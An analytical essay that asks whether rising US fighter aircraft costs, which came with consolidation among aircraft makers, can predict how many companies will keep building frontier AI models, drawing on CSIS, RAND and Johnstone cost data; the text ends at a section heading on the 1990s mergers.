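# Rising fighter aircraft costs as a guide to how many companies will build frontier AI

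## The comparison and the argument behind it

A fighter is a military jet designed mainly to shoot down other aircraft, though most modern ones also attack targets on the ground. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with abilities at or near the best available when it comes out. Both cost a great deal to develop, both have become far more expensive, and very few companies make either. Fighters have the longer record, in which each US generation cost more than the last while most of the companies that made them merged or left the business. The same may happen to frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models. Whether it does depends partly on which kind of cost is growing, which depends on how each industry makes and sells its product.

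### How a fighter programme works

The F-35 Lightning II is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. It is the Pentagon's largest procurement programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, 23 years after development began. Lockheed Martin had by then produced more than 990 of the jets, so development and production overlapped for years. The US plans to buy 2,470, including 14 for flight testing.

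The US government is close to being a monopsony, the only buyer in a market, although Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026) also counts 19 foreign customers. US military research budgets pay for development, with contributions from seven allied governments. A company that has won a fighter programme therefore does not have to fund the whole design itself and hope to recover the money from sales.

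### How a frontier model reaches its users

An AI developer produces each model with a training run, in which thousands of chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The finished model is a file that the developer can copy onto as many machines as it can get. Customers usually pay to use those copies, by subscription or by the token (a fragment of text about the size of a syllable). Some developers instead publish the parameters so that anyone can run and adapt the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

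Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the costs into a large fixed cost for initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each area of use, and a low running cost. They add that one model can edit text, plan holidays, check code and give health advice, so a developer can spread the training cost over many markets.

An AI developer can also spread its costs over many customers. Philipp Dubach, in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (2026), puts government contracts at 92.5% of Lockheed Martin's revenue, 5% of OpenAI's and 2% of Anthropic's. AI developers fund training with money from investors and from sales to businesses and the public, and investors lose their money if a model fails commercially.

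### Fixed, marginal and unit cost

Fixed cost is what a company must spend before the first copy of a product exists, however many copies it then makes. If the company cannot recover the money by leaving the market, the cost is also sunk. Marginal cost is what the company spends to make one more copy. Unit cost is what the buyer pays for one copy, which for a fighter is roughly the marginal cost plus the company's profit.

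The F-35 makes a workable example. The Pentagon's estimate for research, development and testing is $106.6 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*. The magazine's *What Each F-35 Variant Really Costs Right Now* gives the price of one more F-35A, the Air Force version, as $92.0 million, up from $82.5 million in the previous production lots. Had the programme ended after 100 aircraft at that price, each would have cost about $1.16 billion, nearly all of it development. Over 2,470 aircraft, development comes to $43 million each and the average to $135 million. But the next aircraft still costs about $92 million, however many came before it. (The true average is higher, about $217 million, because the Pentagon's $536.2 billion total also covers spare parts, production support and two more expensive versions, among other things.)

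The more answers an AI model gives, the less its training adds to the average cost of each. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at over $100 million. Korinek and Vipra report that in late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 per 100,000 tokens for a successor, GPT-4o, and that this was probably close to the cost of producing them. These figures are old but adequate for illustration. Using them, a 1,000-token answer costs one cent to produce. If the model gives a million answers before the developer retires it, the average cost per answer, including training, is $100.01. With ten billion answers, the average falls to two cents, and with a trillion, training adds a hundredth of a cent to each.

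The buyer pays a fighter's price for every aircraft, while the developer pays a model's training cost once, before the first customer arrives. The two best-known cost trends differ in the same way. Augustine's Law, named after the Pentagon official and later aerospace executive Norman Augustine, is the observation that the price of a US tactical aircraft grew about fourfold each decade, far faster than the budget that pays for it. *Updating Augustine's Law* (2024), by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, extends his price series to the present and, like the original, leaves out research and development. The usual AI trend consists almost entirely of research and development costs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the models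 that use the most computation has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

A like-for-like comparison would compare the cost of training an AI model with the F-35's $106.6 billion development cost, and the price of an AI answer with the price of a fighter. The price of an answer has been falling. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in the 20 months after it released GPT-4.

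The two kinds of cost also put pressure on companies in different ways. When each fighter costs more, a government with a limited budget buys fewer of them. CSIS notes that the Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighters in fiscal year 2025, 72% fewer than in 1985. With fewer orders, fewer production lines can stay open. When training costs more, customers can still buy as many answers as they like, but each developer has to find more money before it sells any. Either process could leave only a handful of companies, but evidence that the first did so in aircraft doesn't automatically show that the second will in AI.

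AI fits the textbook case less neatly for two reasons. First, each answer costs little to produce, but the total is large. Goldstein and Salib estimate that answering ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion, against a speculative $1 billion to train GPT-5. Second, a developer pays for each model only once but has to keep paying for new ones. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra found that each of the four top-ranked developers had released or updated its best model within the past three months. By contrast, the Pentagon expects to fly the F-35A until 2083.

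### The argument

The comparison yields an argument with four premises, the last of which is the forecast:

1. The cost of US fighter aircraft grew exponentially.
2. That growth reduced the number of companies that make them.
3. The cost of frontier AI models is growing in the same way.
4. Frontier developers will therefore become few.

With fewer companies to watch, a government might have more oversight leverage, meaning the practical power to learn what a developer does and to change it. More of the economy would also depend on each remaining company, so any of them could become a single point of failure, a supplier whose loss stops everything that depends on it.

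Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. In the CSIS paper, which has "the Age of AI" in its subtitle, Allen and Goldston ask whether uncrewed jets flown by AI can break the price trend, but they do not discuss the market for AI models. Dubach does expect AI companies to end up like the defence contractors, but because of access to classified networks and government-funded computing power, not because of mergers or development costs. Hooper (2025), in *Another Last Supper and a New Era of Defense Giants*, sees a repeat of the 1990s aircraft mergers among newer defence-technology firms such as Anduril and Shield AI, which are not frontier developers.

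People who expect few AI companies tend to compare AI to industries other than fighter aircraft. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares it to the railroads and warns that a crash could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared it to cloud computing in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that cloud computing has "three, maybe four" players because entry takes so much capital and skill, and that he expected the same number in AI.

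### What would count for and against it

The growth of fighter prices is the best documented of the four premises. The CSIS series is not adjusted for inflation, so the premise would be weaker if inflation explained most of the growth, but Allen and Goldston say that adjusting would leave the overall story much the same. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, put the price of the next crewed fighter at $300 million, which would continue the trend. He put the price of an uncrewed jet to fly beside it at $25–30 million, which would break the trend if uncrewed jets end up doing the fighter's work.

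It is harder to show that rising prices drove companies out. Dubach recounts how 51 prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the government for whole weapon systems, became five within a few years of 1993. But he attributes this to the collapse of military budgets after the Cold War and to a Pentagon dinner where officials told executives that most of their companies would not survive. Consolidation may even have raised prices, since CSIS lists it among the causes of their rise. The best evidence for the premise would be companies that left while budgets were growing because they could no longer afford to stay ready for the next competition.

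The pace of growth in AI costs is not in much doubt. At 2.4-fold a year, a cost grows tenfold in a little over two and a half years, while fighter prices took about 20 years by CSIS's reckoning. It is less clear that the two kinds of growth are alike, even leaving aside the difference between a price and a fixed cost. One reason is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach a given capability with less computation. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that these improvements halve the cost of training a model of given ability every eight months. They also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that in late 2024 reported training a model well ahead of GPT-4 for just over $5 million, though they acknowledge that this sum excludes the research behind the model. Still, a latecomer may be able to match last year's best model cheaply. If that is generally so, the rising cost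 of the most advanced models is a poor guide to the cost of staying in the business. Korinek and Vipra also observe that the growth has a limit, because no sector can outgrow the whole economy forever.

People have argued most about the forecast itself, nearly always without mentioning aircraft. Vipra and Korinek, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) links rising training costs to market concentration, because only a few companies can afford them. tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, quotes a memo that leaked from the French developer Mistral in 2023: "an oligopoly is shaping up".

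The chip analyst Dylan Patel makes the boldest version of the argument in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. By Patel's figures, computing power costs $10–15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. A company that turns $10 of capacity into $50 of revenue can spend the difference on training and outbid everyone else for the next batch of chips. This argument depends on revenue as much as cost, so it could hold even if training stopped getting more expensive.

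The record of new entrants is evidence against all this. Korinek and Vipra had described a market with one clear leader, but when they revised their paper about a year later, in late 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib argue that a fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large compared with the market, and $1 billion of training is not large for a company that takes in more than $13 billion a year. Amodei has qualified his own view, telling Fortune (2026) in August 2026 that the need for computing power does tend to concentrate economic power, but that this is very different from saying only one or a few companies will exist.

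Some of the disagreement is about which companies to count. "Three or four" may be right for companies with a claim to the best model in the world but badly wrong for companies whose models are good enough to sell. The forecast would look doubtful if new companies kept joining the first group, and much stronger if developers dropped out one after another, citing the cost of training.

Amodei took a hopeful view of the consequences when he told Dwarkesh Patel that safeguards can start with the current players, since their number is limited for now. Hooper's account of defence contracting suggests the opposite. Once only one contractor can do a job, Hooper argues, it dictates terms, timelines and costs, and the government is its captive. Dubach describes an episode from February 2026 that fits this worry rather well. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on military use, the US government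 ordered its agencies to stop using the company's technology, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same evening. The government could punish one supplier because it had another. To show that having fewer companies gives the government more leverage, one would need cases where officials got information or changes from a company they could not replace.

The F-35 programme already has a small example of the danger of single points of failure. Delays to one new radar have forced the Pentagon to accept jets without it, according to Breaking Defense. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a larger risk, in which finance, healthcare and cybersecurity all use the same AI system and a single fault affects all three. The risk would be smaller if users kept a second supplier ready, or an open-weight model they could run themselves. But if the surviving models were so alike that they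 failed together, the risk would be larger and a few more developers would not help much. In the same interview, Amodei doubted that three or four companies "all building models that are derived from the same thing" would keep one another in check.

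## How fast fighter costs grew, and why

Norman Augustine first stated his law in 1967, as an official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and published it in full in 1979. He had plotted the price of US tactical aircraft (fighters and ground-attack aircraft) from a Wright brothers' machine of 1910 onwards, and found that it rose fourfold every ten years. Augustine (2015), in a preface to *Augustine's Laws and Major System Development Programs*, calls the rate "independent of everything else", including performance, quantity and inflation. He projected both the price and the defence budget forward, and found that by 2054 the whole budget would buy one aircraft.

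Augustine meant this partly as a joke, but people still cite the law as evidence that fighter costs grow exponentially. The costs do grow exponentially, but much more slowly than he thought.

### The 2054 forecast

Augustine's rate, a fourfold rise each decade, is 14.9% a year and multiplies the price by 16 over 20 years. CSIS restates the law as a tenfold rise every 20 years, which is only 12.2% a year.

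Augustine published charts, not exact figures. Johnstone (2022), in *Augustine's Law*, reads from the charts that the price of an aircraft grows 15% a year and the defence budget grows 2.5%. On those trends, one aircraft would have cost $6.24 billion in 2019, and the budget would have been $351 billion.

The crossing date follows from four numbers. Let C be the price of an aircraft today and g the factor by which it grows each year (1.15 for 15% growth). Let B be the budget and h its growth factor. After t years the aircraft costs C × gᵗ and the budget is B × hᵗ. Setting the two equal and taking natural logarithms gives:

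t = ln(B / C) / (ln g − ln h)

With Augustine's numbers, the numerator is ln(351 / 6.24), or 4.03, and the denominator is ln 1.15 − ln 1.025, or 0.115. Dividing them gives a t of 35 years, and 35 years after 2019 is 2054.

By 2019, however, a fighter actually cost about $146 million and the budget was $689 billion. Augustine's trend was wrong by a factor of two for the budget and 43 for the aircraft. Johnstone estimates that fighter prices had grown only 4% a year since 1980. Putting these values into the formula moves the date a very long way:

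| Aircraft price in 2019 | Budget in 2019 | Price growth | Budget growth | Lines cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.24 billion | $351 billion | 15% | 2.5% | 2054 |
| $146 million | $689 billion | 15% | 2.5% | about 2092 |
| $146 million | $689 billion | 5% | 2.5% | about 2370 |
| $146 million | $689 billion | 4% | 2.5% | about 2600 |
| $146 million | $689 billion | 4% | 4.3% | never |

The last row uses the budget's actual growth rate. Augustine's budget line implies about $134 billion in 1980, and reaching $689 billion by 2019 requires growth of 4.3% a year. At that rate, the budget grows slightly faster than the aircraft's price. Among the slower rates, a difference of one percentage point in price growth moves the date by more than two centuries, so no particular year is reliable.

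Augustine still defended his date in 2010, when The Economist updated his chart and found the growth continuing. He told the magazine, "We are right on target," and by 2015 he had refined the date to July 23, 2054. This is hard to square with actual fighter prices. On Johnstone's reconstruction of the trend, a fighter would have cost about $1.8 billion in 2010. Even if costs grew tenfold every 20 years from the $27 million that Augustine's line implies for 1980, a fighter would have cost $1.7 billion by 2016. CSIS's own figure for the F-35 in that year is $140 million.

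### What the prices show

Augustine's series has several problems besides the extrapolation. It isn't adjusted for inflation and doesn't account for how many aircraft the Pentagon bought. Johnstone adds that Augustine never defined "unit cost". The F-35's unit cost can be $92 million or $217 million, depending on the definition.

Each aircraft takes less labour as more are built, because workers get faster with practice. *Augustine, costs and defense industries* (Hartley, 2022) describes the usual rule that each doubling of total output cuts the labour per aircraft by a fixed share. This share is traditionally 20%, so the 100th aircraft takes about 23% as much labour as the first. The saving per doubling was nearer 15% for the F-22, a stealth fighter that preceded the F-35. For the F-35 it was 9%, so its 100th aircraft took 53% as much labour as the first. Prices can therefore fall within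 a generation of fighters while rising between generations, and comparing an early copy of one type with a late copy of another would distort the trend.

Johnstone estimates the cost of the 100th aircraft of each type, in 2018 dollars. He uses flyaway cost, which covers the finished aircraft with its engines and electronics but not spare parts or development. His sample is 23 fighters and attack aircraft that entered service between 1949 and 2016. The trend line through them rises from $2 million in 1949 to $134 million in 2019, or 6.6% a year after inflation. Part of the increase came from size, because fighters got heavier and a heavier aircraft costs more. The cost per pound of empty weight rose more slowly, from $198 to $4,087, or 4.4% a year.

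He then separates weight from generation. The first generation of jet fighters, from about 1945 to 1955, flew below the speed of sound and usually had no radar. The second added supersonic speed, radar and guided missiles. The third combined air combat and ground attack in one aircraft, and the fourth had better electronics and manoeuvrability. The fifth added stealth, meaning shapes and materials that make an aircraft hard for radar to detect. "Generation 4.5" contains only the Navy's F/A-18E/F, an upgraded fourth-generation design.

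In Johnstone's equation, a 10% heavier aircraft costs about 12% more, and each generation multiplies the cost by its own factor. Weight and generation together account for 93% of the variation in cost. The table gives his results for an imaginary 30,000-pound fighter, along with each generation's actual yearly output when the 100th aircraft was built. The last column is a performance score, on which an early F-4 Phantom, a third-generation fighter, rates 10.

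| Generation | Average year of entry into service | Cost of a 30,000-pound fighter | Yearly output | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1950 | $12.0 million | 510 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1957 | $21.2 million | 125 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 1965 | $27.4 million | 110 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 1977 | $50.7 million | 78 | 20.2 |
| 4.5 | 1999 | $80.3 million | 39 | no score |
| 5 | 2011 | $113.2 million | 33 | no score |

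On average, the cost rises 57% from one row to the next. Multiplying cost by output puts yearly spending on each type at roughly $6.1 billion in the first generation and between $2.6 billion and $4 billion in every later one. These estimates are crude because the real aircraft did not all weigh 30,000 pounds, but they are consistent with a buyer whose budget is more or less fixed.

The table also shows that growth slowed. The cost of the imaginary fighter rose 5.5% a year from the first generation to the fourth, then 2.4% a year from the fourth to the fifth.

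Johnstone describes the 4% annual growth since 1980 inconsistently. In his analysis, it is in ordinary dollars and 1.5 times the rate of inflation, but in his conclusion it is 4% "excluding inflation". His data fit the first version. Starting from $27 million per fighter in 1980, growth of 4% a year gives roughly $125 million by 2019, not far from the actual $146 million. Growth of 4% on top of inflation would have given about $350 million. So the 4% includes inflation, and real growth since 1980 is roughly 1.3% a year. That is lower than the 2.4% from the generation table, but I wouldn't put much weight on either number, because the data include only three aircraft since 1980.

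An earlier study had similar results. Eskew (2000), in *Aircraft Cost Growth and Development Program Length*, found real cost growth of 5% a year across 17 aircraft from 1950 to 1980. Using the older aircraft, he predicted that the F/A-18E/F would cost $65 million in 1990 dollars, while the Pentagon estimated $49 million. The gap suggests that growth had slowed, but it is within the margin of error.

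British combat aircraft prices have also risen, by an estimated 5.8% a year in real terms since the 1950s, according to *Intergenerational Equipment Cost Escalation* (Davies, Eager and colleagues, 2012), a study for the UK Ministry of Defence. In 1983 the defence analysts David Kirkpatrick and Philip Pugh had estimated 8.3%, but other researchers cannot get the data behind that figure.

Fighter costs grew exponentially, but not at one steady rate. At 4% a year, costs take 59 years to rise tenfold, rather than the 20 years CSIS gives, which makes the contrast with AI training costs even greater.

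### Whether buyers got more for the money

Augustine wrote that unit cost was "most closely correlated with the passage of time", and much less closely with speed, weight or manoeuvrability. He argued that this was because new technology opens up new possibilities, and designers cram them all into the next aircraft.

Eskew's figures count against the first part of this. The year of first delivery alone explains less than 40% of the variation in cost among his 17 aircraft. Adding weight, top speed and yearly output raises that to more than 90%. But costs still rise 3.3% a year for aircraft of the same weight and speed, built at the same rate.

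That remainder could be waste, or it could be performance that weight and speed don't measure, such as radar, missiles and electronics. Johnstone uses a score that measures more of this performance. The consultancy TASC devised it in 1980, and it includes payload, range, manoeuvrability, navigation, survivability and the ability to find and engage targets. Johnstone finds that the score accounts for 85% of the variation in cost, far more than time explains in Eskew's sample.

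The comparison isn't decisive, because performance rose over time and Johnstone does not put both performance and time into one equation to see which matters more. The scores also stop at the fourth generation, so we can't use them to judge whether the F-22 and F-35 were worth the extra money. Dividing cost by score for the imaginary 30,000-pound fighter gives about $3.1 million per point in the first generation, $2.2 million in the second, $2.0 million in the third and $2.5 million in the fourth. On this rough measure, a given amount of performance cost no more in 1977 than in 1950, although an up-to-date fighter cost four times as much.

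In the British study, Davies and colleagues conclude that changes in the equipment's characteristics explain most, if not all, of the growth in cost, but their figures for combat aircraft don't support this. Allowing for weight lowers their estimate of cost growth only from 5.8% a year to 5.7%, though weight may be a poor measure of what a modern fighter can do.

### Why prices kept rising

Even if performance explains much of the price, it doesn't explain why governments kept paying for more of it. RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) separates economy-driven causes, such as the cost of labour, equipment and materials, from customer-driven ones. The armed services can't control the first group, while the second comes from what they ask for. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, highlights the demand for stealth and low weight,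 along with regulations that protect American industry, the environment and workers' health.

*Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes*, a press account of the RAND study, reports that materials and equipment rose from 45% of an aircraft's cost in 1970 to 62%, partly because of expensive metals such as titanium. But RAND mainly blames buyers who chose quality over quantity. The F-35 has 130 subsystems, up from 15 on the F-16 of the 1970s, and software manages more than 90% of its functions, up from 40%.

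Kirkpatrick (2003) thinks buyers had little choice but to pay more for fighters. *A UK Perspective On Defence Equipment Acquisition* compares weapons to "tournament" goods, such as star footballers or presidential campaigns, whose value depends on beating a rival. A fighter that was excellent ten years ago is not much use against a better one. Each side therefore pays for improvements, the other side catches up, and both end up with more expensive aircraft and roughly the same relative strength. Kirkpatrick calls this a rational response to the threat. He argues that only a global treaty freezing military technology could stop it, and that such a treaty would be nearly impossible to negotiate or enforce.

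CSIS is much more critical. It cites a 2009 study by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which found that cars and computer chips had improved enormously with almost no growth in cost. CSIS blames the way the Pentagon sets requirements, mergers among suppliers, and cost-plus contracts, under which the government repays a contractor's costs and adds a profit. Its best example is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. NASA's cost model predicted that development would cost $3.977 billion under a normal government programme, or $1.7 billion under a more commercial one. SpaceX spent about $400 million, including the cost of an earlier rocket.

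Kirkpatrick rejects comparisons with consumer goods as "spurious and misleading", since a washing machine does not have to defeat another washing machine. The same objection applies to the Falcon 9, which has to reach orbit but does not have to defeat an opponent. The rocket is good evidence that government programmes cost more than they need to, but weaker evidence about why costs grow. Waste can make every generation of fighter expensive, but it makes each generation more expensive than the last only if the waste keeps getting worse.

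Britain offers a partial test of the contract explanation. Its Ministry of Defence used cost-plus contracts after the Second World War, and a new head of procurement, Peter Levene, switched to open competition and fixed prices from 1985. Davies and colleagues estimate that combat aircraft costs grew 5.8% a year in 1955–1988 and 4.8% a year in 1990–2008, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the later period contains few new designs. Its aircraft were updated versions of the Tornado, from the 1970s, and the Typhoon, whose origins go back to 1979.

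Small production runs probably contributed to cost growth. Eskew estimates that doubling yearly output cuts unit cost by about a quarter. If that held across Johnstone's whole range, the fall from 510 aircraft a year to 33 would roughly triple the cost of each one. The total increase was a little over ninefold, so other causes would account for another threefold increase. A more direct estimate comes from RAND, which calculated that 75 more F-22s would cost $145 million each at a steady production rate and $170 million each at a reduced one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Options Presented*.

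Small production runs may make fighters more expensive, but high prices may also lead the Pentagon to buy fewer. Johnstone suspects that high prices and better performance drove output down more than low output drove prices up, though he describes this as intuition. The two effects can also reinforce each other, in which case Eskew's estimate overstates how much small runs raised costs.

Prices do not explain every fall in orders. According to the press account of the RAND study, the Pentagon bought 193 fighters in 1975, 300 in 1985, 24 in 1995 and 66 in 2005. Prices rising by a few per cent a year cannot account for the drop from 300 to 24 in a decade. The government cut its orders because the Cold War had ended.

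Airliners are close to a control group for fighters, because they use similar technology but airlines buy them to make money and they don't have to survive combat. Johnstone collected list prices for 46 passenger jets and found that real prices per pound grew 2.4% a year for short-range models and 2.0% for long-range ones, about half the 4.4% for fighters. List prices are an imperfect guide, since manufacturers often sell early copies below cost. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that about half the growth in fighter costs is common to jet aircraft in general. Rivalry, shrinking orders and the Pentagon's way of buying would have to account for the rest.

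None of these figures includes design, the closest counterpart to AI training, but design costs seem to have risen as well. Kirkpatrick (2004), in *Trends in the costs of weapon systems and the consequences*, argues that new military technology is raising the fixed costs of weapon projects relative to their variable costs. Development times support this indirectly. Eskew found that each extra $1 million of unit cost, in 1990 dollars, was associated with another 1.7 months of development, and the F/A-18E/F took more than 11 years from programme start to first delivery. Johnstone also finds longer development among fighters that entered service after 1990, but no clear trend before then, so this evidence too depends heavily on three aircraft.

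### Prices in 2026

The F-35 is still the main US fighter in production. MiGFlug's *F-35 Costs Jump $51 Billion* (2026), an article on an aviation website, reports that the estimated cost of buying the US fleet rose by about 10% between late 2023 and August 2026. It attributes the increase mainly to engines, spare parts, support and software, and says that unit prices have "broadly held". That slightly understates the change in unit prices, since the F-35A's price recently rose by about 12%, though inflation would account for some of that.

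The next crewed fighter is now called the F-47, and the Air Force wants 185 of them. The $300 million estimate from Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, dates from 2024.

If prices had risen from the F-35's $140 million in 2016 at the 15% a year of Augustine's Law, they would have passed $300 million by 2022. At 4% a year, they would reach $300 million in about 2035. If the F-47 entered service at that price in 2030, prices would have grown 5.6% a year since 2016, which is faster than the recent trend but well below 15%. CSIS warns that Air Force fighters have a history of exceeding their first estimates, so the F-47's final price could well be higher.

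The Air Force's main attempt to escape the trend is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jet that Kendall priced at $25–30 million. But its direct predecessor, the Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft programme, aimed to build a drone for $3 million ("attritable" means cheap enough to lose in combat). The expected price of a "low-cost" uncrewed fighter therefore rose eight- to tenfold in about eight years, or at least 30% a year.

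The price rose because the Air Force moved from a cheap drone to a more capable one, which is the customer-driven growth that RAND describes. CSIS worries that the pursuit of performance will push the price up further. Hartley expects drones to become possible substitutes for fighters, but he suspects that drones may cost just as much by the time they can replace fighters.

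## Why the number of aircraft makers fell

Fighter costs kept rising after the Second World War, but the number of companies making fighters stayed level for a decade or more at a time between drops. The sharpest drop came in the 1990s, when costs were growing fairly slowly. The end of the Cold War explains the timing of that drop better than aircraft prices do. Cost still mattered, because it was one reason the Pentagon started so few new fighters, and a company with no new fighter to design eventually loses the ability to design one.

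### What the two counts measure

The best-known figure for the decline, which Dubach repeats, is that 51 prime contractors became five. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) applies this figure to all "aerospace and defense prime contractors", not just aircraft makers. It cites the 2002 *Final Report* of the Commission on the Future of the United States Aerospace Industry, which states less precisely that "more than 50 companies" had combined into Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon.

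The commission's chart of the mergers lists about 75 names, going back to 1980. They include shipyards, the tank maker Chrysler Defense and the business-jet maker Gulfstream. Some companies appear more than once because they sold divisions to different buyers. General Dynamics, for example, has separate entries for its fighter, missile and space businesses. Two of the five survivors, General Dynamics and Raytheon, were not making combat aircraft by then.

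*Competition and Innovation in the U.S. Fixed-Wing Military Aircraft Industry* (Birkler, Bower and colleagues, 2003), a RAND study requested by Congress, counts only prime contractors that specialised in fighters, attack aircraft or bombers. There were five to seven of these between 1920 and 1935 and about 16 in 1945. The number fell to 11 by the mid-1950s, eight by the mid-1970s and three by 2000.

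Wartime mobilisation produced the 16 companies of 1945, so "16 to 3" exaggerates the peacetime decline, which was from 11 to three. The final figure of three is also debatable. In a companion study, *The U.S. Combat Aircraft Industry 1909-2000*, Lorell (2003) counts two credible developers, because Northrop Grumman was not leading any major crewed aircraft programme in 2000.

Lorell's wider count, which includes makers of helicopters, transports and airliners, fell from about 20 in the late 1980s to 11 in 2000. That is a drop of 45%, compared with 63% for combat-aircraft prime contractors.

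### Costs and companies over time

If rising costs drove companies out, most should have left when costs were rising fastest. Johnstone's estimates for a hypothetical 30,000-pound fighter allow a rough check. The growth rates below are adjusted for inflation and measured from one generation's average entry date to the next's.

| Years | Yearly growth in fighter cost | Combat-aircraft primes |
|---|---|---|
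| 1950–1957 | 8.5% | fell to 11 by the mid-1950s |
| 1957–1965 | 3.3% | steady at 11 |
| 1965–1977 | 5.3% | fell from 11 to 8 |
| 1977–1999 | 2.1% | steady at 8 until 1990, then fell to 3 |
| 1999–2011 | 2.9% | steady at 3 |

The pattern fits reasonably well up to 1977, since companies left in the periods of faster growth. It does not fit after that, because the number of companies fell most in the period with the slowest growth, and none left when growth picked up again.

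Changes in orders fit the record better than rising costs do. In the 1930s, companies entered the business because they expected foreign air forces and airlines to buy more aircraft, and wartime production then brought in other companies. After 1945 the government cancelled huge production plans, and five of the 16 companies were gone within about ten years. The number of companies fell again in the 1990s, as fighter orders collapsed at the end of the Cold War.

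The decline from 11 to eight is the hardest to explain by a collapse in orders, because it happened in the middle of the Cold War. Lorell links it to a slower pace of development. At one point in the early jet age, the Air Force alone was paying for eight jet-fighter and seven jet-bomber projects. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the Air Force and Navy together began full development of only four new fighters and one fighter-bomber.

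### How a company loses the ability to compete

Birkler and colleagues explain the decline in terms of design teams. Each aircraft company kept a core group of engineers who worked out ideas for the next generation of aircraft. When the company won a contract, this group formed the nucleus of the much larger organisation that turned the idea into a working weapon. Between contracts, the company had to keep the group together.

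Aircraft makers funded their design teams through design studies for the Pentagon, their own money, and a research allowance that they could recover through production contracts. A company building hundreds of fighters could therefore support a design team fairly easily. One that had lost its last production contract had to pay for the team itself or find enough small studies to keep it busy.

When the Pentagon starts fewer programmes, each company gets fewer chances to design an aircraft. Engineers leave or lose their skills, and the team becomes too small to produce a credible bid. The company can then leave the business, merge with a competitor, or become a junior partner on another company's aircraft. RAND estimated that a company could last two to four years between major development programmes.

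RAND called the smallest company that could survive this way a minimum viable firm. In 1992 it estimated that such a firm needed a core design team of about 1,000 engineers and technical managers, with a budget of $100 million a year. In 2003, after asking the three remaining prime contractors for data, it raised the estimate to 1,000–2,000 people and $250–500 million a year. At that rate, a firm would spend $1–2 billion during a four-year wait for the next programme.

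The cost of the team is a fixed cost, and the closest equivalent in the aircraft record to the cost of staying at the frontier in AI. Between the two studies, it seems to have grown by somewhere between 9% and 16% a year, while fighter prices grew by about 4% a year. The cost per team member rose from about $100,000 to $250,000, far more than inflation.

The comparison is weak, though. The 2003 figure includes support staff and reflects what three large companies actually spent, which might be more than the minimum. RAND gave two possible reasons for the growth: modern aircraft needed a wider range of skills, and each remaining company had to cover more types of aircraft. If the second reason is right, consolidation itself raised the cost of staying in the business.

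By 2003, RAND had also stopped assuming that one company must employ the whole team. Lockheed had built the F-22 with Boeing and was developing the F-35 with Northrop Grumman, and suppliers typically accounted for about half the cost of an aircraft. Sharing the work lets a company stay in the business without winning every competition, but it also makes the remaining companies partners as well as rivals.

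### Checking RAND's arithmetic

The best evidence for RAND's explanation is that the number of companies fell at roughly the same rate as the number of new designs. The table counts crewed aircraft, including experimental ones, and uses the average number of prime contractors in each decade. The last row is calculated for the 1990s as if the companies of the 1980s had all stayed in business.

| Decade | New crewed designs | Primes | Designs per prime | Average wait between designs |
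|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 12 | 9 | 1.3 | 7.5 years |
| 1980s | 9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 9 years |
| 1990s | 5 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 8 years |
| 1990s without mergers | 5 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 16 years |

(RAND gives the 1980s total as nine in one place and ten in another, which makes little difference.)

The waits of eight or nine years run from the start of one design to the start of the next, and a single design can occupy a team for several of those years. A company that can survive only two to four years without work might therefore get through them. Waits of 16 years would have been very hard to survive without other work.

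Birkler and colleagues also wrote that without the mergers, each company would have had less than one new design every two decades. Their own figures for the 1990s don't support this, because five designs among 8.2 companies is one per company every 16 years. The claim is right only for the four designs of the 1990s that went into production, or one per company every 20.5 years.

Counting drones changes the result even more. The traditional primes also began four uncrewed designs in the 1990s. With these included, each of eight companies would have averaged one new design every nine years, almost exactly as often as in the 1980s. RAND argued that these early drones helped keep engineers in practice, but needed far fewer resources than a crewed fighter and so couldn't replace one as a source of work. The shortage of designs was real, but its severity depends heavily on how much a drone counts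 relative to a crewed aircraft.

The number of designs and the number of companies fell together, but their ratio doesn't show that one caused the other. If the end of the Cold War had cut both at once, the ratio would look the same. RAND also found that research funding per prime contractor rose over the period, because fewer companies were sharing it. But a decision about a single programme could now determine whether a company stayed in business.

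### The "Last Supper" and the mergers

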